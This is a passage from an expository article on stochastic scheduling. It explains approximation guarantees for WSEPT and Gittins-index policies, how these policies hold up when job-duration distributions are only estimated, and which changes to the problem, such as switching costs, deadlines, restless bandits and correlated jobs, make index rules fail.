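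Jäger and Skutella found a way to apply results about known durations to random ones. A WSEPT list is usually not in Smith's order for the durations that actually occur, so they consider a modified problem in which each job's weight is its actual duration multiplied by ρⱼ = wⱼ/E[Xⱼ]. The ratio of weight to duration is then always ρⱼ, so the WSEPT list is in Smith's order in every outcome. In the modified problem, its total weighted completion time is therefore at most 1 + β times the optimum for each outcome, where β is about 0.207.

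They then return to the original weights. A non-anticipating policy can't foresee a job's duration, so the job's start time is independent of it. This gives

E[ρⱼXⱼCⱼ] = wⱼE[Cⱼ] + ρⱼVar(Xⱼ).

Let V be the sum of the terms ρⱼVar(Xⱼ), which is the same for every policy. Then

WSEPT + V ≤ (1 + β)(OPT + V),

where WSEPT and OPT are the expected costs of the rule and of the best policy. Since Var(Xⱼ) is at most Δ·E[Xⱼ]² and no job finishes sooner than its own duration allows, V is at most Δ·OPT. The rule therefore costs at most 1 + β(1 + Δ) times the optimum, which is 3.07 at Δ = 9. To reduce this to 2.67, Jäger and Skutella apply the same argument to the time at which each job is half done.

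### Where the square root comes from

The new proof uses a better lower bound on the best policy's objective value. For any group of jobs with known durations, the sum of each job's duration times its completion time is at least half the sum of the squared durations plus half the sum of the squared machine loads. The proof therefore needs a lower bound on the squared loads that holds for every schedule.

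The earlier bound allows all jobs to be split freely, which makes all loads equal. Von Aspern and colleagues keep the longest jobs whole, one on each machine, and split only the others. They compare this to pouring water, with the small jobs filling the least loaded machines to a common level. In their example, four machines share jobs of 16, 5, 4 and 3 hours and six jobs of 2 hours. Equal loads would be 10 hours each, and their squares would add up to 400. But one machine has to work for at least 16 hours, so the others fill up to 8 hours each and the squares add up to 448.

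This matters more when durations are random, because a very uncertain job is occasionally very long, and the earlier bound is computed as if that job could be split across all the machines. For a single job with Δ = 9 on two machines, the earlier inequality implies only that the expected completion time is at least −1.5 times the job's mean duration, which is useless. The new inequality raises this lower bound to the mean duration, which is the best possible.

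The other half of the proof is an upper bound on the squared loads of any list schedule. It contains a parameter ν between 1 and 1.5, and leads to a guarantee equal to the larger of

1/(ν(ν − 1)) and 1 + (1 + Δ)(ν − 1)/(2ν).

Only the second expression contains Δ, so a smaller ν reduces the effect of uncertainty but raises the first expression. At Δ = 9 the best choice is ν = 4/3, where both are 2.25. For large Δ, if ν = 1 + x, the two expressions are roughly 1/x and Δx/2. They are equal when x = √(2/Δ), where both are about √(Δ/2).

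### What no sorting rule can guarantee

The square root can't be improved, because Cheung, Fischer and colleagues found examples in which the ratio of WSEPT's expected weighted sum of completion times to the optimum grows in proportion to √Δ. Eberle and colleagues proved that for every index policy there are examples in which this ratio grows at least as fast as Δ^(1/4), so changing the formula for the index wouldn't remove the problem. Both results hold even with equal weights and only two kinds of job. Nobody yet knows whether WSEPT has a guarantee independent of Δ when the number of machines is fixed. For weighted jobs, no policy of any kind yet has a guarantee that holds for all distributions.

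Deciding in advance which machine will do each job is worse still. Suppose 1,000 machines have 9,000 identical jobs. Each job takes no time with probability 0.9 and ten hours with probability 0.1, so its mean is one hour and Δ is 9. About 900 jobs will be long. If each free machine takes the next job, a machine is almost always available, and jobs finish after about one hour on average. If each machine is instead assigned nine jobs from the start, many jobs wait behind a long one while other machines are idle. The i-th job on a machine then finishes after i hours on average, so the overall average is five hours.

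The ratio of 5 is more than twice WSEPT's guarantee of 2.25. Skutella, Sviridenko and Uetz proved in *Stochastic scheduling on unrelated machines* that, in general, no guarantee for policies with fixed assignments can be better than Δ/2.

### A factor of 2 for jobs that can be interrupted

If the machines can interrupt jobs, a version of the Gittins policy keeps the expected weighted sum of completion times to at most twice the optimum, however uncertain the durations are. Megow and Vredeveld proved this for any weights and any finite discrete distributions, even if jobs become available at different dates unknown in advance. With m machines, their policy runs the m available jobs with the highest indices. It updates a job's index only when the job reaches the end of its current quantum, the stretch of work that maximises the index.

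The proof for jobs that are all present at the start compares the m machines with a single one. While a job waits, all m machines are busy with quanta that come before its last one in the single-machine Gittins order. Its completion time is therefore at most its own duration plus 1/m times its completion time under the Gittins policy on one machine. Adding up over the jobs gives two terms, and neither can exceed the optimum:

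- The weighted sum of expected durations, because no job can finish in less than its own duration.
- The single-machine Gittins cost divided by m, because one machine that is m times as fast could imitate anything the m machines do.

For A and two B's on two machines, the first term is 78 and the second is 138/2 = 69. The optimum is therefore at least 78. The policy's cost is at most 147, and its actual value is 93.

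The argument fails if jobs can't be interrupted, because a single fast machine is then not always better than several slow ones. The fast machine can get stuck on one long job while all the others wait, whereas a long job occupies only one of the slow machines and the rest can keep working.

No factor below 2 holds for this policy when jobs have different release dates, even if durations are known. Megow and Vredeveld also studied a version that recomputes the indices continuously. They proved the same factor for it on one machine with release dates, but they expect the true factor to be much lower. The worst known example has a ratio of 1.215.

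When all the jobs are present at the start and have equal weights, the ordinary Gittins policy does much better on large batches. Weiss showed that its expected cost is within an additive constant of the optimum, so the relative loss shrinks to zero as the batch grows. Huang and Weiss, in *Preemptive scheduling of stochastic jobs with a two-stage processing time distribution*, studied identical jobs that may finish after a first stage or need a second. They found no simple optimal policy, but SERPT, a simpler rule than Gittins, was also close to optimal.

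### Queues with several servers

When jobs keep arriving, the Gittins policy is also close to optimal with several servers, and at high load the relative difference vanishes. Scully and colleagues compare k servers, each with speed 1/k, with a single server of speed 1. The single server can imitate the others, and the Gittins policy is optimal for it, so its mean response time is a lower limit for any policy on the k servers. If the variance of the durations is finite, the Gittins policy on k servers exceeds this limit by at most

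(k − 1) · E[X] · (ln(1/(1 − ρ)) + ln(1 + c²) + 4.811),

where c² is the squared coefficient of variation and X is the duration at full speed. For a queue of A's and two servers of half speed, this gives:

| Load | Mean response time with one fast server (hours) | Largest possible excess with two servers (hours) | Excess as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15.6 | 34.6 | 222% |
| 0.9 | 28.4 | 38.0 | 134% |
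| 0.99 | 259 | 49.6 | 19% |
| 0.999 | 2,565 | 61.1 | 2.4% |

The bound is not very informative at moderate loads. But it grows only with the logarithm of 1/(1 − ρ), while the response time in this queue grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ).

The excess stays small because k servers waste capacity only when there are fewer than k jobs. The same is true for the relevant work at each rank, described in the section on arriving jobs. While at least k jobs have relevant work, the Gittins policy keeps all k servers busy with it, so they can fall behind the single server only when at most k − 1 jobs have relevant work. The identity that converts relevant work into numbers of jobs then turns this limit into a bound on response time.

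For the ratio to approach 1 as the load approaches 1, Scully and colleagues require E[X² ln X] to be finite, counting only durations above one unit of time. This condition is slightly stronger than finite variance. A weaker form of the bound on the excess holds even when the variance is infinite, as long as E[X^a] is finite for some a above 1.

### Irregular arrivals and setup times

The Gittins policy may also fall short of the optimum when arrivals aren't Poisson or idle servers need time to restart. *Performance of the Gittins Policy in the G/G/1 and G/G/k* gives a three-term bound on how far the mean number of jobs in the system can exceed the optimum.

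- Several servers add at most 3.775 · (k − 1) · ln(1/(1 − ρ)) jobs.
- Non-Poisson arrivals add at most λ(A_max − A_min) jobs. Here A_max and A_min are the largest and smallest values that the expected time to the next arrival can take, given the time since the last one.
- Setup times add at most 2(k − 1) + λ(A_max + k·E[Uₑ]) jobs, where E[Uₑ] is the mean setup work remaining at a random moment during a setup.

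With Poisson arrivals, A_max equals A_min and the second term is zero. If jobs arrive exactly every 6.25 hours, the expected time to the next arrival ranges from 6.25 hours down to zero, and the term is 6.25/6.25 = 1. On a single server without setups, the Gittins policy then averages at most one more job in the system than the best policy. The term is finite for many arrival patterns, but not when the gaps between arrivals have a heavy tail, because the expected time to the next arrival then keeps growing.

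Only the first term, the one for having several servers, grows without limit as the load rises. In a queue of A's with Poisson arrivals and two half-speed servers, each needing one hour's worth of full-speed work to restart, this term rises from 6.1 jobs at load 0.8 to 17.4 at load 0.99. The term for setups is 3.16 jobs at load 0.8 and approaches 3.20 as the load approaches 1. The Gittins policy therefore remains optimal in the limit of heavy load. With several servers, this result requires the same condition on durations as before, and its proof assumes that the queue doesn't grow without limit at any load below 1, an assumption nobody has yet proved in general.

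With one server and Poisson arrivals, the Gittins policy has the lowest mean number of jobs at every load among policies that never idle unnecessarily, even when the server has setup times. This is because setups add the same amount to that mean under each of these policies. The proof requires the restriction on idling because a policy that may leave a job waiting on purpose can also choose when the server restarts.

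## What if the distributions are only estimated?

The reward per expected time rule needs only the mean duration of each job, and errors in the means raise the expected cost by a limited factor. Suppose every estimate is within a factor α of the true mean, in either direction. (From here on, α is this error factor, not the discount rate.) The expected cost of a fixed list is a sum of weights times means, so using the estimates changes it by at most a factor α. The list with the lowest estimated cost therefore has a true expected cost at most α² times that of the best list, because its true cost is at most α times its estimated cost, and the best list's estimated cost is at most α times its true cost. For A and B, the worker chooses the wrong order only if the estimates make A look shorter than B, and the expected cost is then 84 instead of 78.

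The Gittins index depends on the whole distribution, and some errors in estimating that distribution matter far more than others. In each row below, the worker follows the index calculated from the distribution they believe A has. B still takes four hours.

| Belief about A | Truth | Cost | Best possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% chance of taking 1 hour, otherwise 9 | 24% chance | 90.72 | 90.48 |
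| 1 h 3 min or 9 h, equal chance | 1 h or 9 h | 72.15 | 72.00 |
| 1 h or 9 h, equal chance | 1 h 3 min or 9 h | 84.15 | 72.45 |

In the first row, the error leads the worker to try A first when B should go first, but the two policies are nearly equally good at that point. In the second, the worker spends three minutes too long on A when A is long. In the third, the worker drops A three minutes before it would have finished and leaves it unfinished for the four hours B takes. Finishing B first, without trying A, would have cost only 78.15.

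### Jobs dropped just before they finish

Moseley and colleagues showed that the loss from such an error has no upper limit. To measure the error, they call the distributions of a true duration X and a predicted duration Y α-close if, for every length x,

(1/α) · P(X > αx) ≤ P(Y > x) ≤ α · P(X > x/α).

The α outside the probabilities allows the chances to be wrong by that factor, and the α inside allows the same for the lengths. Changing a duration from 1 h to 1 h 3 min gives α = 1.05. Changing the chance that A is short from 50 to 45 per cent gives α = 1.1, because the chance that it exceeds an hour rises from 50 to 55 per cent. Two exponential distributions are α-close if their means differ by a factor α. Two Pareto distributions whose tails fall as different powers are not α-close for any α.

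The measure uses ratios because predicted probabilities can differ only slightly from the true ones and still omit information needed to order the jobs. Suppose the worker believes that every job takes exactly one hour, but each actually has a tiny chance of taking much longer, and how much longer varies from job to job. The predicted and true probabilities are almost the same, but the prediction doesn't help the worker order the jobs that run past the hour.

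The example changes the batch described earlier, in which each of n identical jobs takes n² hours with probability 1/n and one hour otherwise. The worker still believes this, but the short jobs actually take 1 + ε hours. The worker gives every job one hour, finishes none of them, and then runs the jobs to completion one after another, unable to tell the few long jobs from the many that need only another ε hours.

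With 100 jobs and an ε of 36 seconds, the expected total completion time is about 515,000 hours, compared with 20,100 under the index for the true distribution. Never interrupting a job would give 510,000 hours, so the trial hours increased the total. For large n, the ratio of the expected total to the optimum is about n/4, however small ε is.

In this batch, a worker could soon notice the mistake, because if the prediction were right, the chance that the first three jobs all ran past the hour would be one in a million. But in the general problem, each job has its own distribution and the worker sees only one duration from each, so an overrun may be due to a bad prediction or just bad luck.

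### Working a little longer on each stretch

Robust Gittins, a policy by Moseley and colleagues, keeps the order of the stretches in the Gittins list but makes each one α times as long. If the worker believes that A takes one or nine hours and allows for a 5 per cent error, the worker first tries A for 1 h 3 min. When the short duration really is 1 h 3 min, this policy is optimal, at 72.45. Moseley and colleagues proved that its expected total completion time is at most α⁶ times the optimum, which is 1.06 times for α = 1.01 and 1.34 times for α = 1.05.

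The proof compares the policy's cost and the true optimum with the optimum of the predicted problem. The cost of a list of stretches is a sum of terms, most of which are the chance that one job is still unfinished when its turn comes, multiplied by the expected time that the worker has just spent on a stretch of another job. Going from the predicted distributions to the true ones raises the chance by a factor of at most α. It raises the expected time by a factor of at most α², with one α for the change in probabilities and one for the longer stretch. The policy therefore costs at most α³ times the predicted optimum. Since α-closeness is symmetric, the same argument works in reverse. If the predictions were correct, the best list for the true distributions, with its stretches lengthened, would cost at most α³ times the true optimum. The predicted optimum can't be higher than that, so the policy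 costs at most α⁶ times the true optimum.

The worker has to know α in advance, and Moseley and colleagues leave open whether a policy can work without knowing it. For A and B, guessing too high is much safer than guessing too low. If the short duration is really 1 h 3 min, allowing for a 50 per cent error costs 73.80, while allowing for 4 per cent costs 84.39 because the worker gives up 36 seconds too early. The proof also assumes that every job has finitely many possible durations and that all jobs are present at the start.

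### When the index is nearly right

For a queue with new arrivals, a theorem in Scully's thesis bounds the loss from errors in the index. If the worker uses an index that is within a factor γ of the true one at every age, in either direction, the mean response time is at most γ² times the optimum. If all the errors go in the same direction, the bound improves to γ times the optimum, as in the section on arrivals.

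*Empirical Gittins* (Ramakrishna, Harlev and Scully, 2025) applies this theorem to inaccurate probabilities. Suppose the worker has the right list of possible durations, but the ratio of the estimated probability to the true one varies between b and c. Each ratio of expected time to chance of finishing is then wrong by a factor of at most c/b, and so is the index. By the theorem, the mean response time is at most (c/b)² times the optimum.

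They then asked how many past durations the worker needs to record. If a job has k possible durations and the rarest has probability q, then

n ≥ (2 + ε)/(qε²) · ln(2k/δ)

recorded durations are enough to estimate every probability to within a fraction ε, except with probability δ. The mean response time is then at most ((1 + ε)/(1 − ε))² times the optimum. For a queue of A's, about 7,200 records guarantee a loss of at most 22 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

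The actual loss is usually far smaller. With only 100 records, a typical error in the share of short jobs is five percentage points. If the worker puts the share at 45 per cent, a new A seems equivalent to a job with 2.22 hours left instead of 2, so the worker stops interrupting long jobs slightly too early. At load 0.8, this error adds about four seconds to a mean response time of 15.6 hours, by the formula in the section on arrivals.

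The guarantee doesn't help with continuous distributions, because the number of records it needs grows with the number of possible durations. The index of a sample also differs greatly from the index of a smooth distribution. It rises sharply just before each recorded duration, where the sample suggests that a job is about to finish, and drops just after it, so no useful γ covers both the rise and the drop.

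### Using a sample as it is

The index computed from a raw sample still works for continuous durations. Ramakrishna, Harlev and Scully (2026) proved this in *Empirical Gittins for Data-Driven M/G/1 Scheduling with Arbitrary Job Size Distributions* by comparing tails, meaning the chances that a job lasts longer than a given length. If the predicted and true tails are within a factor α (e^ε in the paper) of each other at every length, the index for the prediction gives a mean response time at most α⁴ times the optimum, even if the predicted density is completely wrong.

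The expected time that a job spends between two ages depends on the tail over that range divided by the tail at its start, so the estimate is off by a factor of at most α². When the worker uses the estimated distribution, the number of jobs calculated from relevant work is therefore also off by a factor of at most α². The policy based on that distribution minimises the average of this estimated number. Comparing its true average number of jobs with the optimal policy's adds a factor of at most α² for each policy, so its true average is at most α⁴ times the optimum.

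No sample can match the tail everywhere, since it contains no information about durations beyond its longest record. But with probability at least 1 − δ, the two tails stay within a factor e^ε up to a length ℓ if

n ≥ 3 ln(2/δ) / (P(X > ℓ) · ε²),

for any ε below 0.6. One solution is to truncate: the worker treats every job that reaches age ℓ as having the lowest priority, and serves such jobs only when no others are waiting, latest arrival first. The mean response time is then at most

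e^(4ε) · (optimum) + P(X > ℓ) · [λE[min(X, ℓ)²]/(2(1 − ρ)²) + E[X | X ≥ ℓ]/(1 − ρ)].

The second term covers the jobs that reach ℓ. A larger ℓ usually reduces this term, but the tail estimate is then based on fewer records. With ε = 0.05 and an ℓ that 10 per cent of jobs exceed, the worker needs about 44,000 records for 95 per cent confidence. Even then, the first term alone allows a loss of 22 per cent.

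Without truncation, the proof needs another way to limit the effect of very long jobs. Ramakrishna and colleagues showed that when the index is computed from n records, any one job counts in the identity as at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, whatever the true distribution. This sum grows only like the logarithm of n, and is about 7.5 for 1,000 records. Few jobs run long enough for the sum to matter, so the excess shrinks to zero as n grows if the variance of the durations is finite.

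The speed of convergence depends on how quickly the tail falls. Suppose it falls at least as fast as the power −θ of the length. At a fixed load, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the bounds on the relative loss shrink like this:

| θ | With truncation | Raw sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | n^(−0.20) | no such bound |
| 3 | n^(−0.29) | n^(−0.22) |
| Very large | n^(−0.33) | n^(−0.25) |

For light tails, reducing the bound tenfold takes 1,000 times as many records with truncation and 10,000 times as many without. If a higher load cuts the spare capacity 1 − ρ to a tenth of its previous value, keeping the same bound takes about ten times as many records with truncation and about 1,000 times as many without.

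In simulations, however, the raw sample usually did better than the truncated one. Ramakrishna and colleagues tried samples of 10, 100 and 1,000 durations at loads of 0.8 and 0.98, with 100 trials of each. With 1,000 durations, the index computed from the raw sample was often close to optimal. The truncated version matched it in only one case, with 1,000 Pareto durations at the higher load. The researchers suspect that their bound for the raw sample is too pessimistic.

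An index estimated from a small sample can still do worse than first-come first-served, which needs no index. For durations clustered around 1, 6 and 14, first-come first-served is only 7 per cent above the optimum at load 0.8. An index based on ten records did worse than first-come first-served, one based on 100 did about as well, and one based on 1,000 did better. Ten records were enough for a large improvement with Pareto durations between 2 and 500, for which first-come first-served takes 5 times the optimum at load 0.8 and 11 times at 0.98.

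### Why one small error is ruinous and another isn't

These results are consistent with the example in which an error of 36 seconds multiplied the cost by 25, because the two definitions of closeness allow different errors. Moseley and colleagues let the lengths shift as well as the probabilities, while Ramakrishna and colleagues compare the tails at the same length. In the batch of 100 jobs, the predicted chance of lasting longer than 1 hour and 18 seconds is 1 per cent, and the true chance is 100 per cent. The distributions are 1.01-close by the first definition, but their tails differ by a factor of 100 at that length, so an α⁴ bound would guarantee almost nothing.

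When only the probabilities are wrong, the batch proof works without longer stretches. Each direction then loses a factor of α² instead of α³, so the total factor is α⁴, the same as for the queue.

Estimates from a sample of exact durations have errors in the probabilities but not in the lengths. Every recorded duration of A is one hour or nine, and only the proportions vary between samples. If durations are spread smoothly, a small error in length does little harm, because it hardly changes the chance of exceeding a given length, except near the longest possible durations. The danger arises when many jobs finish at nearly the same length and the worker's estimate of that length is slightly too low. The estimate could be too low if a clock rounds down, or if the worker's machine is 1 per cent slower than the one that produced the records.

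This error also increases response times in queues. Suppose every short job in the queue of A's takes a few seconds more than an hour, but the worker computes the index as if it took exactly one hour. The worker then sets each short job aside just before it finishes, and the job waits for the whole backlog and for the trial hours of later arrivals. At load 0.8, the mean response time of short jobs is (16.4 + 1)/(1 − 0.16) = 20.7 hours instead of 1.3. The mean over all jobs rises from 15.6 to 25.3 hours, which is worse than the 21.4 hours of first-come first-served. Moseley and colleagues expect that extending their repair to queues will require new ideas.

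### Rounding the records up

In *Scheduling jobs with unknown size distribution in a M/G/1 queue* (June 2026), Nicolas Gast, Bruno Gaujal and Adrien Obrecht guard against estimates that are too low. They round each recorded duration up to the next point on a grid and use the index of the rounded sample. The worker loses nothing if a job finishes before the grid point, whereas rounding down would make the worker stop just before the job finishes.

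They first proved that this policy approaches the optimum as the sample grows for a worker who can interrupt jobs only at grid points. The durations must lie in a bounded range and have a density there that stays above some positive level and has no jumps. These conditions exclude A and any distribution with a gap between short and long jobs, and are much stricter than those for the raw sample. The proof is simpler, though, because the index itself converges at the grid points and the γ² bound applies.

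A second theorem removes the restriction on interruptions by making the grid finer as the sample grows. But its grid is finer than the first theorem allows for the same sample, so the two theorems can't be combined as stated. A grid with slightly fewer than √n points would satisfy the first theorem and still become finer as the sample grows.

In their simulations, the rounded and raw samples both gave results very close to the optimum, so rounding had no clear advantage when the records were exact. Smoothing the sample with narrow bell curves, a standard way to estimate a density, did significantly worse. Ramakrishna and colleagues had suggested that smoothing might help, but warned that the result would depend on how much smoothing the worker chose.

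### Wrong ages

The worker may know the distribution but not exactly how much work each job has received, for example when a controller receives progress reports over a network. Scully and Harchol-Balter, in *SOAP Bubbles* (2018), assume that every recorded age is within Δ hours of the true one and that the errors are as harmful as possible. In their example, jobs take 2, 7 or 15 hours with equal chance. Even the smallest error can then do serious harm under the Gittins policy, because a record that runs slightly fast makes the worker drop the two-hour jobs just before they finish. At load 0.9, this can raise the mean response time by more than 40 per cent, from 54.6 to at least 77 hours.

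The first correction is to subtract Δ from every recorded age, so that the worker never gives up too early. This isn't enough if the errors can depend on the jobs' true durations, because they may then put a 15-hour job ahead of a 7-hour one when both look equally unpromising. The second correction is to keep the index at each low point for at least 2Δ hours of recorded age. With both corrections and an error of up to half an hour, the mean response time rises by less than 11 per cent.

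### Wrong estimates for individual jobs

In other systems, each job arrives with its own estimated duration, perhaps from a machine-learning model. If the estimates were exact, the best policy would be to serve the job with the shortest remaining time. Treating inexact estimates as exact leads to the opposite mistake from the one in the batch example. Akbari-Moghaddam and Down (2021), in *SEH*, describe a job that takes 1,000 units of time but is estimated to take 900. After 900 units, its estimated remaining time is zero, so no other job can overtake it, and the other jobs must wait for the last 100 units.

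They propose raising a job's priority as it approaches its estimate, then freezing the priority at the level of a new job with half that estimate. Here, a new job with an estimate below 450 could overtake it. The rule needs no distributions, and in their simulations it did better than treating the estimates as exact, unless durations varied very little. When the errors were large, the estimates helped little under any policy.

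*Uniform Bounds for Scheduling with Job Size Estimates* (2021) gives a similar rule with a guarantee. A job's estimated remaining time falls to zero as usual, then rises again if the job overruns, until it reaches the original estimate. When the job estimated at 900 units has run for 950, a new job with an estimate below 50 can overtake it. If every estimate is between b and c times the true duration, the ratio of the mean response time to what it would be with exact durations is at most 3.5c/b. For errors of up to 10 per cent either way, the ratio is at most 4.3. A second bound shows that it approaches 1 as the errors vanish, for any load and any distribution.

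## Which changes to the problem make the index rule fail?

Even when a worker knows every distribution exactly, the Gittins index can fail to give the best order if the problem is changed. Most of the changes below break an assumption of the proof, and some can be handled with a modified index.

### When changing jobs takes time

Suppose switching jobs takes s hours each time, during which no work gets done. The index policy for A and B switches once if A is short and twice if A is long, so its expected cost rises from 72 to 72 + 12s. Finishing B first needs one switch and has an expected cost of 78 + 6s. The index policy is therefore worse when a switch takes more than an hour.

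One remedy, from Asawa and Teneketzis, gives each job two numbers. A job that the worker is already set up for keeps its Gittins index. For any other job, the expected time in the ratio includes the setup. If the first job of the day needs a setup too, new A's and B's have indices of 3/(1 + s) and 6/(4 + s) for s up to 3, and the expected costs are:

| Setup time s | Ordinary index | Adjusted index | Best policy |
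|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 hours | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| 1.5 hours | 108 | 108 | 105 |
| 3 hours | 144 | 132 | 132 |

The adjusted index starts with A whenever s is below 2, although the break-even point is still 1. The index counts the setup for A's trial hour but not the second setup the worker needs to return to A if the trial fails. The error is small here. In *Computing an Index Policy for Bandits with Switching Penalties*, Niño-Mora found the adjusted index close to optimal in a wide range of tests with two or three projects.

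Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, proved that no index is always optimal when switching jobs has a cost, even if every switch costs the same and the index may depend on whether the job is in progress. The current job's index should depend on the cost of coming back to it only if the worker might come back after leaving, and whether that could happen depends on the other jobs.

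*Multi-token Markov Game with Switching Costs* (Li and Liu, 2021) gives a short numerical proof for a worker who wants to finish any one job as soon as possible. In its example, expressed in minutes, switching jobs takes 1 minute. Jobs X and Y each begin with a 1-minute step, after which X has an 80 per cent chance of needing another 100 minutes and Y has a 40 per cent chance. Otherwise, the job is finished. The worker is set up for X.

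- Working on X is exactly as good as a job that is certain to be finished in 5 minutes, including the switch to it, since 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.
- Switching to Y is exactly as good as staying on a job that is certain to need 4 more minutes, since 2 + 0.4 × (1 + 4) = 4.

Any optimal index must therefore rank Y above X. But when X and Y are the only jobs, starting with X takes 34.6 minutes on average, while switching to Y first takes 34.8 minutes.

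Li and Liu also prove that following an index like the adjusted one gives a result within a constant factor of the optimum when the worker needs to finish one job and every switch carries the same penalty. For several jobs with different travel times between them, their method visits the jobs in a fixed order, never goes back, and uses the Gittins index only to decide when to give up on a job.

An index rule can still be optimal when jobs come in groups and only switching groups requires a setup. Van Oyen, Pandelis and Teneketzis (1992) proved this in *Optimality of index policies for stochastic scheduling with switching penalties* for groups whose jobs share one duration distribution, when no new jobs arrive. If jobs can't be interrupted, a group of n jobs of weight w with setup time s acts like one long job, and the swap argument shows that its index is nw/(s + nE[X]). With a ten-hour setup,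 ten uninterruptible A's have an index of 60/60 = 1, while a single B has 6/14, or about 0.43. The A's should therefore go first, although B has the higher reward per expected time when the setup is ignored.

The time lost to an interruption may also grow with the work already done. *Queuing for Inference* (Ni and Tripathi, 2026) studies requests to a language model, which build up stored data as they run. After an interruption, the server has to reload or recompute this data. If the hazard rate is strictly falling, the endless switching between equal jobs described earlier takes up all the server's time, and the queue grows without limit.

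Their remedy is to use a few priority levels. A job gets a fixed amount of uninterrupted work at each level before it drops to the next, and at the last level it runs to the end. Suppose a queue of A's has two levels and a one-hour first turn, and resuming a long job takes c extra hours. The average work per job is then 5 + c/2 hours. At the arrival rate that gives a load of 0.8 without this extra time, the queue is stable if c is below 2.5 hours. Ni and Tripathi describe optimal scheduling as an open problem when interruptions take extra time.

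### Deadlines

If only jobs finished by hour 4 count, B should go first, because it is certain to finish in time, whereas starting with A gives only an even chance of finishing any job by then.

The better order depends on how much time is left. With three hours left, A should go first, since B can't finish in time. With five hours, both orders give 1.5 completions on average.

With a deadline, the index rule can fail even if the index is recomputed as time runs out. Suppose four hours remain and a three-hour job is worth 5. If the only other job takes two hours and is worth 3, the worker should do the three-hour job. If there are two such two-hour jobs, the worker should do both, for a total of 6. The choice between a three-hour job and a two-hour job therefore depends on which other jobs are waiting, and an index computed only from one job and the time remaining doesn't include that information.

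A random deadline with the same chance of arriving in every hour causes no such difficulty, because it is equivalent to exponential discounting. Banks and Sundaram cite a proof by Berry and Fristedt that the index theorem holds only with discounting of this form.

Scheduling uninterruptible jobs with a fixed shared deadline is known as the stochastic knapsack problem, where the time available is the knapsack's capacity and the durations are the items' random sizes. Li and Liu report that one version is PSPACE-hard, but that several methods guarantee a constant fraction of the best possible value. PSPACE-hardness is considered stronger evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness. If the worker also has to travel between jobs, choosing each job in response to events can beat the best fixed list by more than any constant factor, but the advantage grows extremely slowly, at most in proportion to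 the logarithm of the logarithm of the time available.

### Jobs that change while they wait

Now suppose B deteriorates, taking d hours longer for each hour it waits before the worker starts it. The index policy then costs 72 + 9d, because its trial hour on A lengthens B, which delays A's completion when A is long. Finishing B first still costs 78, so it is the better policy when d is above 2/3, meaning each hour of waiting adds more than 40 minutes to B.

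Researchers call projects like this restless bandits, and the standard method for them is the Whittle index. In a simple example, a worker can pick fruit from one of two plots each day. Plot P yields 4 if it was last picked one day ago, 6 if two days ago, and 7 if longer ago. Plot Q always yields 5.

To find P's index, consider P alone and pay the worker a subsidy m for each day they leave it unpicked. If rₖ is the yield after k days, picking every k days earns an average of

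(rₖ + m(k − 1))/k

a day. Picking every day and every second day are equally good at m = 2, since both earn 4. Every second day and every third day are equally good at m = 4, and every third day and every fourth at m = 7. P's index is therefore 2, 4 or 7, depending on whether the last picking was one, two or at least three days ago.

Q's index is always 5, so the worker should pick Q twice and then P, for an average of 17/3, or about 5.67 a day. A worker who always took the larger immediate yield would alternate between the plots and average 5.5. The Whittle index is optimal here because Q is equivalent to a fixed subsidy of 5.

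Whittle's index rule usually isn't optimal with several changing projects. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) explains that Whittle obtained the index by relaxing the problem. If the worker must serve M projects at each step, the relaxed problem requires only that M are active on average. The subsidy then acts as a price for the worker's time, so each project can be solved separately. The solution gives an upper limit on what any policy can earn in the original problem, but it may require the worker to serve more than M projects at some steps and fewer at others.

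The method also requires each project to be "indexable", which means that if resting is better than working in some state, raising the subsidy never reverses that. Niño-Mora's review covers several ways to check this, but researchers have often assumed part of the proof.

Whittle conjectured that the loss per project would vanish as the numbers of projects and workers grew in proportion. Scully and Terenin note that the Whittle index gives a good policy under certain conditions, and that newer policies do even better under more general conditions. The general problem is PSPACE-hard even if every project changes in a fully predictable way. Researchers have guarantees for some special classes. For example, *Approximation Algorithms for Restless Bandit Problems* (2007) proves a factor-2 approximation guarantee for one class of projects with switching costs.

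Switching costs are a case of restlessness, because a job changes from "set up" to "not set up" as soon as the worker leaves it. Niño-Mora used this connection to quickly compute the adjusted index described in the first example.

### When one job's length reveals another's

Suppose B is waiting along with two linked jobs of weight 6, which always take the same time as each other, either one hour with probability 0.2 or nine hours otherwise. Each linked job has an index of 6 × 0.2 = 1.2, based on a one-hour trial. B's index is 1.5, so the index policy finishes B first. Its expected cost is 205.2, even if the worker updates the second linked job's distribution after seeing how long the first one takes.

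Starting with the trial hour costs only 202.8. If the first job finishes in that hour, the worker knows the other is short too and does it next. Both then finish four hours earlier than they would after B, while B finishes two hours later. If the first job doesn't finish, the trial has delayed B by an hour. Starting with B would be right if the two durations were independent.

The index omits the value of what the worker learns about other jobs, and this value can be arbitrarily large. With ten linked jobs instead of two, the trial hour reduces the expected cost by 31.2.

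A common remedy is to update all the distributions after each observation and then compute the indices as if the jobs were independent. This method uses what earlier jobs have revealed but ignores what later ones might reveal. Scully and Terenin describe its use in Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the highest point of an unknown function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate. Nearby points tend to have similar values, so evaluating one point gives information about many others. In tests by Xie and colleagues, the index matched or beat most rival methods, but nobody has yet proved how far from optimal it can be.

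### A choice of how to do a job

Suppose the worker can do A in two ways and must choose one before starting. The risky method takes one or nine hours as before, and the sure method takes exactly 4.5 hours. If A is the only job, the sure method is better, since the risky one takes five hours on average. If B is also waiting, the risky method is better because it allows the policy that costs 72, while the best order with the sure method costs 75.

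To see why the other jobs matter, suppose again that the worker pays 1 an hour and wins a prize r for finishing A. The expected profit is

- the larger of r/2 − 1 and r − 5 with the risky method,
- r − 4.5 with the sure method.

The risky method is better for prizes between 2 and 7, and the sure method is better for larger ones. The option to give up after an hour is valuable when the prize is small, but when it is large the worker will finish the job either way and wants the shorter average time.

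The Gittins policy is still optimal if each job satisfies Whittle's condition, which requires that in every state, one way of working is best at every prize for which working is worthwhile. Job A satisfies the condition if the sure method takes at least five hours, because the risky method is then never worse, or at most two hours, because the sure method is then never worse. The condition fails if the sure method takes between two and five hours.

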